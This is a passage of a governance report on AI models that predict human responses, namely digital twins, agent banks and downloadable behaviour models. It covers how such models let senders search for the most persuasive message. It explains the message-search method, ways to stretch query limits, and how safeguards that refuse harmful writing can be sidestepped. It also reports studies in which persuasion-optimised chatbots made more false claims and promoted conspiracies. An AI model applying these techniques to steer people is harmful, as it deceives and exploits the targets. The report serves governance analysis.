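# Containing AI models that predict human responses: restricted access, data and AI law, audits and secure hardware

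## What a human-response simulator is and how it can be used to manipulate

A human-response simulator is a computer model that predicts how a person or group will respond to a text or situation. A user types in a survey question, a headline, a price or a proposed tax, and the model estimates what people would say or do. Most current simulators run on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learned a good deal about how people tend to respond from enormous amounts of human writing. Companies use simulators to test products before they pay for a survey. Social scientists use them to pilot experiments, and a health agency could use one to compare drafts of a vaccination letter.

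Anyone who can predict people's responses can also choose messages by their predicted effect. This is persuasion if the chosen message works through accurate information and reasons, and manipulation if it works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. A simulator's score does not distinguish the two, because it estimates only how much a message will change people's responses, not why. Efforts to contain these models therefore depend on restricting who may run them, with what data and for what purpose.

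### Prompted and trained simulators

The simplest way to build a simulator is to put data about a person into the prompt of a general-purpose LLM. The data can be a line of demographics, a long questionnaire or an interview. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent bank, a collection of 1,052 simulated people, each based on a two-hour interview with a real American. When a researcher queries an agent, the software inserts that person's whole transcript into the prompt and tells the LLM to imitate them, without changing the LLM itself. Such simulated individuals are often called "digital twins".

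A developer can instead change the model by collecting records of how people responded and adjusting its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, until its predictions fit those records. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Clicks, likes and purchases also work as training data, and online platforms have far more of them.

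*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) compared prompted models with trained ones, using an archive from the news site Upworthy. Between 2013 and 2015, Upworthy showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. When a model with 8 billion parameters was given two headlines from one test and asked which it would click as a reader, it picked the winner 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. After training on clicks from earlier tests, the same model was right 86.5% of the time on later ones. A trained model with only 0.6 billion parameters reached 83.2%, beating Anthropic's much more capable Opus 5.5, which was prompted but not trained and reached 72.1%.

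These figures somewhat overstate the trained models' ability, since the pairs had clearly different click rates. The trained 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 46% of the time at the harder task of finding the best headline in a whole test, which had a little over four headlines on average. The advantage also depends on the behaviour being predicted. For news clicks, a prompted commercial model that could see a reader's history did about as well as the trained one, and neither approach did much better than chance at predicting how long people would watch a video. Still, where the text itself drives the response, behavioural data appears to be scarcer than computing power, since a 0.6-billion-parameter model runs on an ordinary laptop.

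### Populations, individuals and targets

A simulator can predict the responses of a population or of one person, and a model that predicts populations well may predict individuals poorly. *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, provides the best evidence on populations. It draws on 70 preregistered survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans would under each condition of each experiment, and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. Across 469 effects, the predictions correlated strongly with the real results and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar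 and colleagues on much the same archive, put the correlation at 0.85. However, Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology's school of economics, notes that the model estimated effects at around twice their real size.

Individual responses are harder to predict. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) created a digital twin of each participant by putting all their earlier answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences into GPT-4.1's prompt. It then compared the twins' answers with those the same people gave in 19 new preregistered studies. The average correlation across 164 outcomes was 0.20, compared with 0.145 when the prompt contained only demographic information.

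The 500 answers barely improved accuracy (how close the twin's answer came to the person's, where 1 is a perfect match). Twins built with them scored 0.748, twins built only from demographics 0.746, and a prompt with no personal information 0.734, while random guessing scored 0.629. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's on 94% of outcomes. Switching to other base models, up to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, did not fix the poor results, and neither did using Centaur, a downloadable model trained on psychology experiments. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures describe the technology of late 2025.

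This seems to conflict with the results for the Stanford agents, which matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The two teams calculated different correlations, which explains part of the discrepancy. Peng and colleagues point out that the Stanford researchers calculated correlations across questions for each person. Because nearly everyone agrees with some statements and rejects others, a twin can score well on that measure by giving the most common answers. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people for each question, which tests whether the twins capture differences between people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) similarly distinguishes how well twins reproduce an average effect from how much they reveal about each respondent.

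A correlation of 0.20 is weak but can still be harmful. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might predict 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. Both are off by one point on average, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order, which is what someone choosing victims from a long list needs. If scores and traits follow normal distributions, and the score correlates at 0.20 with some vulnerability, the top-scoring 1% of people will average about half a standard deviation above the mean on that vulnerability.

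Accuracy also improves when the operator has real data on how the same people answered related questions. *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had twins of 500 film-raters predict ratings for films as if nobody had yet rated them. The twins' own predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.349. The researchers then used the twins only to learn how a film's ratings relate to those of other films, and applied that relationship to each person's real ratings of those other films. This raised the correlation to 0.516. Even an inaccurate twin can therefore be useful to an operator who also holds the person's records.

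The *modelled person* is the person who supplied the data behind a simulator, and the *target* is the person who receives a message chosen with it. They may be the same individual, as when a shop models its own customer, but often they are not. The Upworthy data contain only counts, with no information about any individual reader, and a model trained on them can pick headlines for people who never visited the site. An interviewee in an agent bank may have consented to every use of her transcript, but her consent does not cover a stranger who receives a message tested on her twin.

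### Message search

The technique that turns prediction into influence is message search, and it takes few steps:

1. The sender picks an audience and an outcome to shift, such as a click, a purchase or support for a candidate.
2. A language model writes a number of candidate messages, *n*, that differ in argument, tone or facts.
3. The simulator scores each candidate by predicting how the audience would respond to it.
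4. The sender sends the candidate with the highest score.
5. If the sender can observe the real responses, they go back into the simulator as training data and the search starts again.

Political campaigns already test advertisements this way, using live respondents instead of a simulator. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. A simulator makes testing cheaper, because scoring another thousand drafts takes only some computing time, and no respondent sees the drafts that fail.

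A short formula gives the size of the benefit. Let σ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, that is, how much the messages really differ in how well they work. Let ρ be the correlation between the simulator's scores and those true effects. Assume that scores and effects are jointly normal, so that a scatter plot of one against the other forms a tilted oval that is densest in the middle, and that the candidates are independent draws. A message whose score lies *z* standard deviations above average then has an expected true effect ρσ*z* above average. For the top-scoring message out of *n*, the expected value of *z* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution; call it m(*n*). Hence:

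expected gain over an average message = ρ × σ × m(*n*)

m(*n*) is about 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000. With a middling simulator (ρ = 0.5) and messages whose effects have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the chosen message beats the average one by about 1.5 points at *n* = 10, 2.5 points at *n* = 100 and 3.9 points at *n* = 10,000.

The gain grows very slowly with the number of candidates, so limiting how many messages a user can score reduces the gain much less than proportionally. Cutting a user from 10,000 scored messages to 100 leaves about 65% of the gain, and cutting to 10 leaves 40%. By contrast, halving either accuracy or spread halves the gain. An error that doubles every score, like GPT-4's tendency to overestimate effects, doesn't reduce the sender's gain, because the ranking stays the same.

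A spread of 2 points is on the high side for finished political advertisements. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues estimate standard deviations of 1.5 points for ads in lower-level races in 2018, 0.5 points for such races in 2020 and 0.3 points for the 2020 presidential race. The average ads in these races moved vote choice by 2.3, 1.2 and 0.8 points, respectively. With ρ = 0.5 and 100 candidate ads, the formula gives gains of 1.9, 0.6 and 0.4 points. These gains are small, and surveys taken right after an ad probably overstate its effect in the field. Still, the gains would make the chosen ad roughly one and a half to nearly two times as effective as the average one, which can matter in a close race.

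The same study gives a reason to doubt that ρ will stay as high in later elections. Features that went with stronger ads in 2018 failed to do so in 2020, so a simulator that learned from one election may rank messages badly in the next. The correlations from the previous pages also can't be used directly as ρ in the formula. Peng and colleagues' 0.20 measures correlation across people, whereas ρ measures it across messages. The 0.85 from the survey experiments is closer to ρ, but it pools studies on many topics, and telling a strong topic from a weak one is easier than ranking rival messages on one topic. Ashokkumar and colleagues also examined 15 megastudies (very large experiments that compare many interventions side by side), which are a better guide. Correlations there were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled experts.

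Joint normality is the assumption most likely to fail, and it fails among the highest-scoring messages, which are the ones a search selects. A search over thousands of candidates finds messages that work, but also messages that the simulator overrates. Jung and An found that headlines with question marks tended to lose in real tests, although the untrained model preferred them. A sender who used that model to search 10,000 headlines would probably choose a question and get fewer clicks. The formula is best read as an estimate for moderate *n*, because the gain may flatten or reverse beyond the range in which anyone has checked the simulator against people.

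### What happens when people receive the chosen messages

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested message search directly on people. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 LLMs, which tried to persuade them of a set position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

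In some conditions, a second model scored the chatbot's draft replies. This "reward model" was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion, so it was a simulator trained on behaviour. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies in one experiment, or 20 in another, and sent only the one with the best score.

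Using a reward model to choose each reply from 12 candidates added 2.32 percentage points of opinion change on open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, went from roughly 6 points to 9, matching or beating a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Solving the formula for ρσ gives about 1.4 points if a whole conversation is treated as a single choice out of 12, which is a simplification because the model chose afresh at every turn. On commercial frontier models the gain was only 0.63 points on average, and one of the two experiments found none. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that those models write more uniform replies, which would make σ small and leave the reward model less to choose between.

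Personalisation had a smaller effect. The team tried giving the chatbot a participant's starting opinion and reasons, training it on personal data, and letting the reward model see demographics and political views. Together these methods added 0.43 points on average, and none exceeded 1 point. This fits the weak individual correlations in the twin studies. Current evidence gives less reason to worry about messages tailored to one person's psychology than about a sender finding the argument that works best on most people and using it on everyone.

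Choosing replies by predicted effect also lowered the share of accurate claims on the open models by 2.22 points. In the combinations of model, prompt and training that were most persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. Nobody had rewarded the models for saying false things. Telling one model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making as many claims as possible. A sender could therefore deceive people without intending to.

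These effects may be smaller outside the study, because the participants were paid crowd-workers who spent nine minutes on average discussing politics with a machine, which few people choose to do. However, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues' simulator learned from tens of thousands of real conversations. A sender without such records has to optimise messages against simulated people alone, and there is less evidence that this works. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studies models optimised for persuasiveness with LLMs as the audience, and acknowledges that real people may respond differently. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) combines experiments on 171 people with a simulator of a target's changing beliefs. The simulator breaks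 each persuasive message into separate claims, updates the simulated beliefs by the rules of probability and then writes the target's next reply. Such a tool could in principle let a sender rehearse an entire conversation.

Results on simpler reactions are mixed. Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) report modest success in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions*, but Jung and An note that those agents did worse than a basic word-frequency classifier. Jung and An also cite two 2026 papers, by Hut and Masoero and by Benomar and colleagues, in which simulated users matched the direction of past website experiments' results 70% to 80% of the time. That is accurate enough to be useful, particularly to a sender who loses nothing when a prediction is wrong.

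### Why the good and bad uses need the same model

A health agency that wants the most effective vaccination message has to rank messages by their effect on people's willingness to get vaccinated. The lowest-ranked message is the one most likely to discourage them. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this misuse with GPT-4 and social media posts about COVID vaccines. As Bickley describes the result, the model might refuse to write anti-vaccination posts but could still help identify which existing posts would do the most damage.

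Refusals protect less than they seem to, because the model that scores the candidates in a message search doesn't have to write them. They can come from another model, from people or from a scrape of the internet. The scoring request can also look harmless, since a researcher who studies misinformation would send the same one.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found a similar symmetry in conversation. They had LLMs argue for or against a conspiracy theory that each of 3,996 Americans was unsure about. Several frontier models, when permitted to lie, could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. An instruction to give only accurate information sharply reduced the models' power to promote conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. However, both safeguards act on the model that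 talks to people, and both depend on someone wanting them in place. Neither makes a separate simulator less accurate, and reducing its accuracy would hurt the health agency as much as the propagandist.

### Five actors who might misuse a simulator

If the capability cannot be separated into safe and dangerous parts, controls have to apply to the people and organisations that hold it. Five kinds of holder matter, and their starting positions are very different.

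| Actor | Starting position | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Outside thief | No permission; wants a copy of the weights or the personal data | Encryption, network defences, guarded machines |
| Customer or approved user | May send queries to the simulator | Vetting, query limits, review of what they ask |
| Insider | An employee or contractor who uses legitimate access against the organisation's own rules | Narrow permissions, a second person's approval, logs that a colleague checks |
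| Developer | Built the simulator, holds its weights and data, and sets the rules for everyone above | Law, outside auditors, hardware that it cannot quietly override |
| Government that can compel the developer | Can order the developer to hand over or run the model | Courts and constitutional limits, or a developer that no longer has what the order demands |

A control that works for one row of the table rarely works for the next. Encrypting the stored weights prevents a thief who copies the disk from using them, but it doesn't restrict customers, because the service still answers their queries. A query limit does restrict customers, but a thief who has a working copy can run it without limit. If the developer releases the weights for download, as Centaur's did, anyone can legally do what a successful thief can.

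An insider and the developer may type exactly the same commands, but the insider acts without authorisation. An engineer who runs a message search for a friend's campaign breaks the company's rules, and the company may catch her through its logs. If the board decides to sell message search to campaigns, the logs will record the searches, but nobody will raise an alarm because the people who read the logs work for the board. Most security measures are tools that a developer uses against others, so restraining the developer requires someone else who can see what it does and has the power to object.

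A law can bind a developer and a regulator can inspect it, but the state that enforces the law may also exempt its own agencies or order the developer to cooperate in secret. If the developer has kept its interview transcripts, its only defense against such an order is a legal challenge. Deleting them beforehand would make it impossible to hand them over.

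## Stanford's agent bank of 1,000 people and its commercial successor

The researchers who built Stanford's agent bank kept their interview transcripts and planned to let outsiders query the agents through a controlled service. They published the plan and its rules for outside users in November 2024, in the supplement to the paper that introduced the agents. Three of them have since founded Simile, a company that sells similar simulations to large businesses, and they now decide how to use and sell a simulator themselves.

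### How the team built the agents

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. They paid each participant $60 for a two-hour interview and a first round of surveys and experiments. The paper was originally titled *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, and many people still know it by that name.

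A thousand long interviews would have needed a large staff, so the team built an AI interviewer that talked with participants aloud. It followed a script from the American Voices Project, an academic interview study of life in the United States. The script begins with the participant's life story and moves on to subjects such as race and experiences of arrest. The interviewer asked 99 scripted questions and improvised about 82 follow-ups per person, and participants spoke about 6,500 words each. Some answers were very private. In one excerpt, which the team published with identifying details removed, a participant describes years of untreated depression at school and a psychiatric diagnosis in adulthood.

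To turn the transcripts into agents, the first version had OpenAI's GPT-4o generate up to 20 observations about each participant in each of four roles: psychologist, behavioural economist, political scientist and demographer. To predict an answer, the software chose the role best suited to the question and put that role's observations into the prompt with the transcript. GPT-4o then described the kind of person who would pick each option, weighed the options for this participant and chose one.

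### What "85% as accurate" means

Two weeks after the first session, the participants answered the same questions again. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, they repeated their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. The agents matched those answers 68.85% of the time. The well-known 85% is the ratio of the two:

normalised accuracy = 68.85% ÷ 81.25% ≈ 0.85

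So the agents got about 69 answers in 100 right. Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, since no simulator can be expected to predict answers that people change within two weeks. But the ratio makes weak predictors look better than they are, because a predictor with no information about anyone still scores well above zero.

The rewritten paper, which replaces GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, gives the baseline needed to see this. The last two columns below are calculated from its accuracy figures on 150 survey questions. The final column places each method on a scale from the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer (0%) to people's consistency with their own answers (100%).

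| Method | Answers right | Ratio to people's own consistency | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Agent with demographics only | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Agent with interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Agent with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Open-weight model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |
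| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

An interview therefore raises an agent's accuracy about halfway from that of a generic guess to the best anyone could expect. That is a real improvement over demographics, which add almost nothing, but much less than a reader might infer from "85%".

The agents did worse at predicting choices about money. Participants played five economic games with real stakes, such as deciding how much of $5 to share with another participant. The first version of the paper reported a normalised correlation of 0.66 for these games, against 0.80 for personality traits. In the rewritten paper, adding interviews and surveys did not improve the predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for the agents with the most information, 0.27 for agents with only demographics, and 0.28 for guessing the average choice. Participants' own choices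 differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The agents tended to choose the option that earned the most, which real people often don't. This suggests that such agents would be more useful to a sender who wants to change people's stated opinions than to one who wants their money, although five games for a few dollars are a narrow test of financial behaviour.

Park and colleagues also reran five published experiments on both the participants and the agents. Agents given both interviews and survey answers exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, but simulated and real effect sizes correlated at 0.92. The exaggeration would matter little to a manipulator, who only needs to know which messages work better than others. However, five effects from unrelated studies are too few to show how well the agents would rank competing messages.

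When the team deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript, the agents' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7%. A thief would therefore not need the full interviews, because a summary of each one would be nearly as useful.

### The access plan

The agent bank consists of data (the interview transcripts and the participants' answers in surveys and experiments) and code that uses the data to simulate responses. The team made the code public but planned to release only a sample of the interviews. The rest would stay on a Stanford server, and researchers would send questions to it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another.

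This is a form of structured access. Toby Shevlane, a governance researcher then at Oxford, described the idea under that name in 2022, when OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 through an API without releasing its weights. A developer that keeps the weights can turn users away, change the rules after a problem and cut off anyone who breaks them, but it has none of these controls over someone who has downloaded a copy.

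Park and colleagues frame the design as three choices:

- **Tasks.** Users could send any question, or only questions from a fixed list. Open questions let a user probe an agent until the answers identify the real participant, even if the user never sees a transcript.
- **Responses.** Users could see each agent's answer, or only summary statistics. Summaries protect privacy but rule out simulations in which individual agents interact.
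- **Users.** The service could admit any researcher who signs an agreement, or only those whose project has approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the ethics committee that reviews research on people. Machine-learning researchers rarely need such approval, so requiring it would slow them down.

The plan combines these choices into two tiers:

| | Aggregated tier | Individual tier |
|---|---|---|
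| Who may use it | Academic researchers who sign a usage agreement | Researchers whose project the team has approved |
| What they may ask | Surveys and experiments from the study; they may suggest new questions for review | Their own questions |
| What they get back | Summary results for a chosen subgroup | Each agent's answer |
| What they must explain | Nothing beyond the agreement | The purpose of the research and its potential harms to people in the agent bank |

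Users must accept limits on commercial use, and the team keeps an audit log so it can loosen or tighten access later. Participants have 25 years to withdraw. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), they can also see in the log what their agents are doing. Park compares an agent to a person's genomic data and argues that the person it portrays should own it and keep control of it.

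Letting participants read the log means that more than a thousand outsiders could in principle notice a use the team had not told them about. How well this safeguard works depends on whether the log is complete and whether participants read it, and a written plan can't guarantee either.

### How the plan would deal with manipulation

The team worried mainly about the people in the agent bank. The supplement discusses data leaks and misuse of participants' identities. In the worst case it describes, someone manipulates an agent's responses to attribute defamatory statements to the real person. Stanford HAI's policy brief adds the risk that people will rely too heavily on simulated results. None of these risks involves harm to the people a message is aimed at.

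The aggregated tier would still block message search, because users cannot enter their own messages. They could learn which subgroups distrust doctors or banks, but ordinary opinion surveys already reveal much of that. A user might get a few messages tested by suggesting them as new questions, but a reviewer would read each one first, which makes a search over hundreds of drafts impractical.

The individual tier allows message search. Suppose the team approves a project on vaccination messages. The researcher writes 100 messages, asks every agent how likely it would be to get vaccinated after reading each one, and ranks the messages by the evening. She could give the top message to a health agency or the bottom one to an anti-vaccine group. Her application could truthfully state that the project poses little risk to participants, since only their agents see the messages. The chosen message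 contains no personal data, so privacy rules would not stop it from leaving the server. The limits on commercial use might deter an advertising agency, but not a party volunteer or a government ministry whose use isn't commercial.

The team could close part of this gap by requiring applicants to state who will receive the messages and what the senders want the recipients to do. That would catch careless applicants and give the team grounds to ban liars. However, the queries would rarely expose a liar, so reviewers would have to rely on the applicant's record and institution.

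#### What a query limit achieves

A query limit would make the individual tier only somewhat safer. By the earlier formula, cutting a user from 10,000 messages to 100 removes only about a third of the gain. Testing even 100 messages on all 1,052 agents takes 105,200 answers, and a limit low enough to prevent that would also block an honest researcher from putting a 150-question survey to the whole bank, which takes 157,800.

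A user can also stretch a quota by asking fewer agents about each message. Suppose she may collect 10,520 answers, enough to test 10 messages on everyone. She could instead test 100 messages on about 105 agents each and accept noisier scores. Let *k* be the number of agents per message, *s* the standard deviation of agents' reactions to the same message, and τ the standard deviation of the messages' average scores. If she picks the agents at random, the noise multiplies the simulator's accuracy, ρ, by

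1 ÷ √(1 + *s*² ÷ (*k*τ²))

With illustrative values of 10 points for *s* and 2 points for τ, the factor is 0.99 for 1,052 agents and 0.90 for 105. By the earlier formula, testing 10 messages on 1,052 agents each gives an expected gain of about 1.5ρσ, while testing 100 messages on 105 agents each gives about 2.3ρσ. The user therefore does better by spreading her quota over more messages, and better still if she first discards weak drafts with an ordinary chatbot that has no quota.

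Query limits work better against some other abuses. Reconstructing a participant's interview from her agent's answers would take a long series of questions about one person. Running a separate search for every target also takes new queries each time, so halving the quota halves the number of people a sender can reach this way. This doesn't apply if he sends everyone the same message, because he then needs only one search.

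#### Withdrawal and copying

A participant who objects to a project she sees in the log can withdraw her agent. She then no longer contributes to the project, but her withdrawal barely affects it. If a random tenth of participants left, the sampling error of the agents' average answers would rise by about 5%. Withdrawals would stop a message search only if a very large share of participants left.

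Anyone can also build similar agents without Stanford's, using the published code, a commercial LLM and their own interviews. Paying 1,052 people $60 each, as Stanford did, costs about $63,000, which a national political campaign or a large company could easily afford. The deletion test suggests that much shorter interviews would be enough. Withholding the transcripts protects the people interviewed, but it does little to stop others from building similar agents.

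### From the research project to Simile

Businesses showed interest before the 1,000-person study existed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Simulating Humans at Scale*, Park recalls that Fortune 500 executives who had seen his earlier simulated town of 25 AI characters asked whether they could run their market research in simulation. He founded Simile with Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, his advisers and co-authors at Stanford, and Lainie Yallen, who came from the business side of AI start-ups. The researchers concluded from the 85% result that the method was good enough to sell. CVS, the American pharmacy company, became a customer after its head of human insights read the paper and wanted the technology. The access plan restricted commercial use of the Stanford agents, but anyone, including the researchers themselves, could build a business on the published method and results.

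In February 2026 Simile raised $100 million in a round led by Index Ventures, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented it. The Next Web's *To find out what customers think, this $2bn startup asks their AI* (2026) reports that Simile raised another $200 million in July at a valuation of $2 billion. Simile's customers include CVS, the consultancy Deloitte and the investment app Wealthfront. In autumn 2025 CVS used 400,000 agents to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile sets its prices partly by the number of agents, so it earns more as its simulated populations grow.

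In *Simulation*, a Latent Space podcast episode recorded after the July round, Park describes how the service works. A customer names a population, such as Californians in their twenties and thirties. Simile recruits people who fit, with their consent and for a reward, collects data from them and builds a model of each person. The customer can then run surveys and experiments on the whole simulated population or any part of it, or use it to test competing product ideas and messages. Some agents can also navigate a website, which lets a company test a design before customers see it.

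Park sorts the data into three types. Interviews supply details about a person's life, including childhood memories and trauma, that he finds surprisingly informative. Transactions and other observed behaviour show what people normally do. He thinks the most important data come from randomised trials, in which researchers change one thing and see whether behaviour changes too. Simile runs many such trials itself. In the kind of trial Park describes, participants visit an online shop and receive whatever they buy, so their choices have consequences. If this works, it would address the weakness seen in the economic games, where what people said about themselves did not help to predict what they did.

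Randomised trials matter so much to Simile because a customer that learns its sales will fall in six months wants to know how to prevent it. Park frames the question as "how can we shape the future?" In the most advanced form he imagines, a customer would give the simulator a goal and get back the steps most likely to reach it. This extends message search from single messages to whole plans, and it is the product's stated purpose. Simile's view of people also leaves room for influence that has little to do with reasons. According to its *Announcing our $100M Series A*, people "believe stories before statistics" and behave differently when nobody is watching. Both health educators and fraudsters need to understand this.

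#### The case for the company

Park's main argument is that organisations make many decisions every day without asking the people affected. Real panels are slow and expensive, and nobody will answer a thousand questions for one company. Agents built from real people could bring some of those people's views into these decisions. He also points out that technology companies already test new designs on the public. If a social media feed spreads hostility, its designers may find out only after it has affected millions of users, but they might discover the problem earlier in a simulation. In the longer term, he hopes to study climate cooperation, bank runs and the early signs of a collapsing democracy.

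The more modest benefits are plausible. Many patients would be healthier if they took their medicine as prescribed, and a pharmacy will probably write better reminders if it tests them on agents than if it doesn't test them at all. CVS also earns money when patients refill prescriptions, so its interests align with theirs. We can learn little from this easy case about customers whose interests conflict with those of the people they write to. The larger hoped-for benefits would require simulators far better than the published ones, which predicted how people divide small sums no better than guessing the average would.

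Predicting people is also different from representing them. An agent may correctly predict that a frightening message will make a patient refill her prescription, but the customer using the agent won't learn that she would have objected to being frightened unless someone thinks to ask.

### What binds Simile

Simile's customers use the agents on its platform, so the company can refuse a project, inspect the questions and close an account, much as Stanford planned to do. It is harder to restrain Simile itself, which has the data, trains the models and profits from their use.

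Simile has put some limits on itself. Asked about politics, Park told Latent Space that there was certainly demand but that the company had not yet worked deeply in the area and wanted guardrails before serving that market. This is sensible, but the company can change its mind without anyone's permission, and at least one of its backers sees politics as part of the opportunity. Bain Capital Ventures' *The Human Layer of AI* lists it alongside business and education among the fields that Simile could transform. The service could also be used to manipulate people outside politics. For example, a lender or a gambling company could use it to find out which offers people struggle to refuse.

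Consent is the other safeguard that Park stresses, and it works better for the people Simile recruits than for records that Simile's customers already hold. Park told Sequoia Capital that companies such as CVS, which has 90 million customers, want to use in-house data to improve the simulations, and that Simile is discussing with them how to do this responsibly and ethically. Those 90 million people did not sign up for a research panel when they shopped at CVS. Data-protection law may give them some say over their records, depending on where they live, but a consent requirement does not protect targets who supplied no data.

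The closest thing to outside scrutiny comes from the polling company Gallup, which is testing Simile's method but is also its partner. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, by Marlar and Ritter, describes how about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel gave in-depth interviews, starting in autumn 2025, from which the partners built agents. Gallup then compared the agents' answers with those of real panel members. The results were close enough to justify further work for the general population, especially on subjects similar to those of the interviews. Gallup now wants to know how fast accuracy falls as questions move away from the interview topics, how well agents reproduce differences between demographic groups, and how quickly they go out of date.

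These are the right questions for deciding whether to trust a simulated survey. They are more useful than Simile's advertised accuracy of 85% to 99%, which, like the original 85%, means little without a baseline. Gallup's own rules also bar it from using simulated responses for its published population estimates or presenting them as human answers. But these questions and rules only address accuracy and honesty about the source of the data. Agents that do better in Gallup's tests are more useful to every customer, including one who wants to manipulate people. Gallup also has an interest in the method's success, even if it tests the method independently, because it is developing new agent banks with Simile.

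At Stanford, the researchers also had to answer to an ethics board. American federal rules require such review mainly for research that the government funds or regulates, so a company that pays for its own interviews is generally exempt. The remaining restraints on Simile are its contracts, the general law and its reputation with the people it recruits, its customers and its partners. Reputation can strongly restrain a company that depends on tens of thousands of people telling it their life stories, but only if misuse comes to light. A patient who gets a reminder from her pharmacy, for example, can't tell whether the sender first tested it on 400,000 agents, or what the rejected versions said.

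## Behavioural models released for anyone to download

Simile keeps its agents on its own platform, but several university groups have published models of human behaviour that outsiders can download and run on their own computers. Three of these releases, Centaur, Be.FM and OdysSim, show how much the risk depends on the data a model was trained on.

### Centaur

Centaur predicts what people will choose in psychology experiments. Psychologists usually build a separate mathematical model for each kind of task, but a team led from Helmholtz Munich, a German research centre, wanted one model for all of them. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) describes how the team first assembled a dataset called Psych-101. It contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments, written out as plain text. The text runs to about 250 million tokens, the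 word fragments that a language model reads. Each record gives the instructions for one participant's session, then the options, choice and result at each step. In many experiments, people choose repeatedly between imaginary slot machines with unknown payouts, while others test memory or planning.

The team trained Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B on the records of nine-tenths of the participants. It left the model's 70 billion weights unchanged and added an adapter, a set of new weights equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training adjusted the adapter so that the model gave higher probabilities to the choices people had made. This took about five days on one A100, a common data-centre chip.

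Centaur assigned an average probability of about 64% to the choices the remaining participants made, compared with 56% for Llama without the adapter and 57% for psychologists' specialised models. These are geometric means calculated from the paper's log-likelihoods. Centaur also beat plain Llama on experiments outside its training data, including one with a new cover story and one with logic puzzles.

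Psych-101 contains little information about its participants, most of whom came from rich Western countries. This may be why Centaur is poor at telling people apart. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 models on games, personality tests and other tasks. Centaur came 18th at predicting individuals but second at reproducing the whole range of a population's responses. Its answers varied 93% as much as real people's, compared with 53% to 70% for the leading general-purpose models.

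Critics have also questioned what Centaur learned. Two teams found that it kept much of its accuracy on a few experiments when they deleted the instructions or kept only the participant's earlier choices. If Centaur only continued patterns in past choices, it would be useless for comparing messages, because their content wouldn't affect its predictions. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained eight smaller models on Psych-101 and tested this on 27 experiments. The models lost only 16% of what they had learned when the instructions were deleted. But their predictions fell below chance when vague placeholders such as "some points" replaced what participants had seen and won, so these smaller models, at least, do depend on the content of the experiment.

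*Nature*'s readers also argued over the bigger claim that Centaur is a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like behaviour. That dispute doesn't matter to a manipulator, because a prediction is equally useful whether or not it explains anything.

### Be.FM and OdysSim

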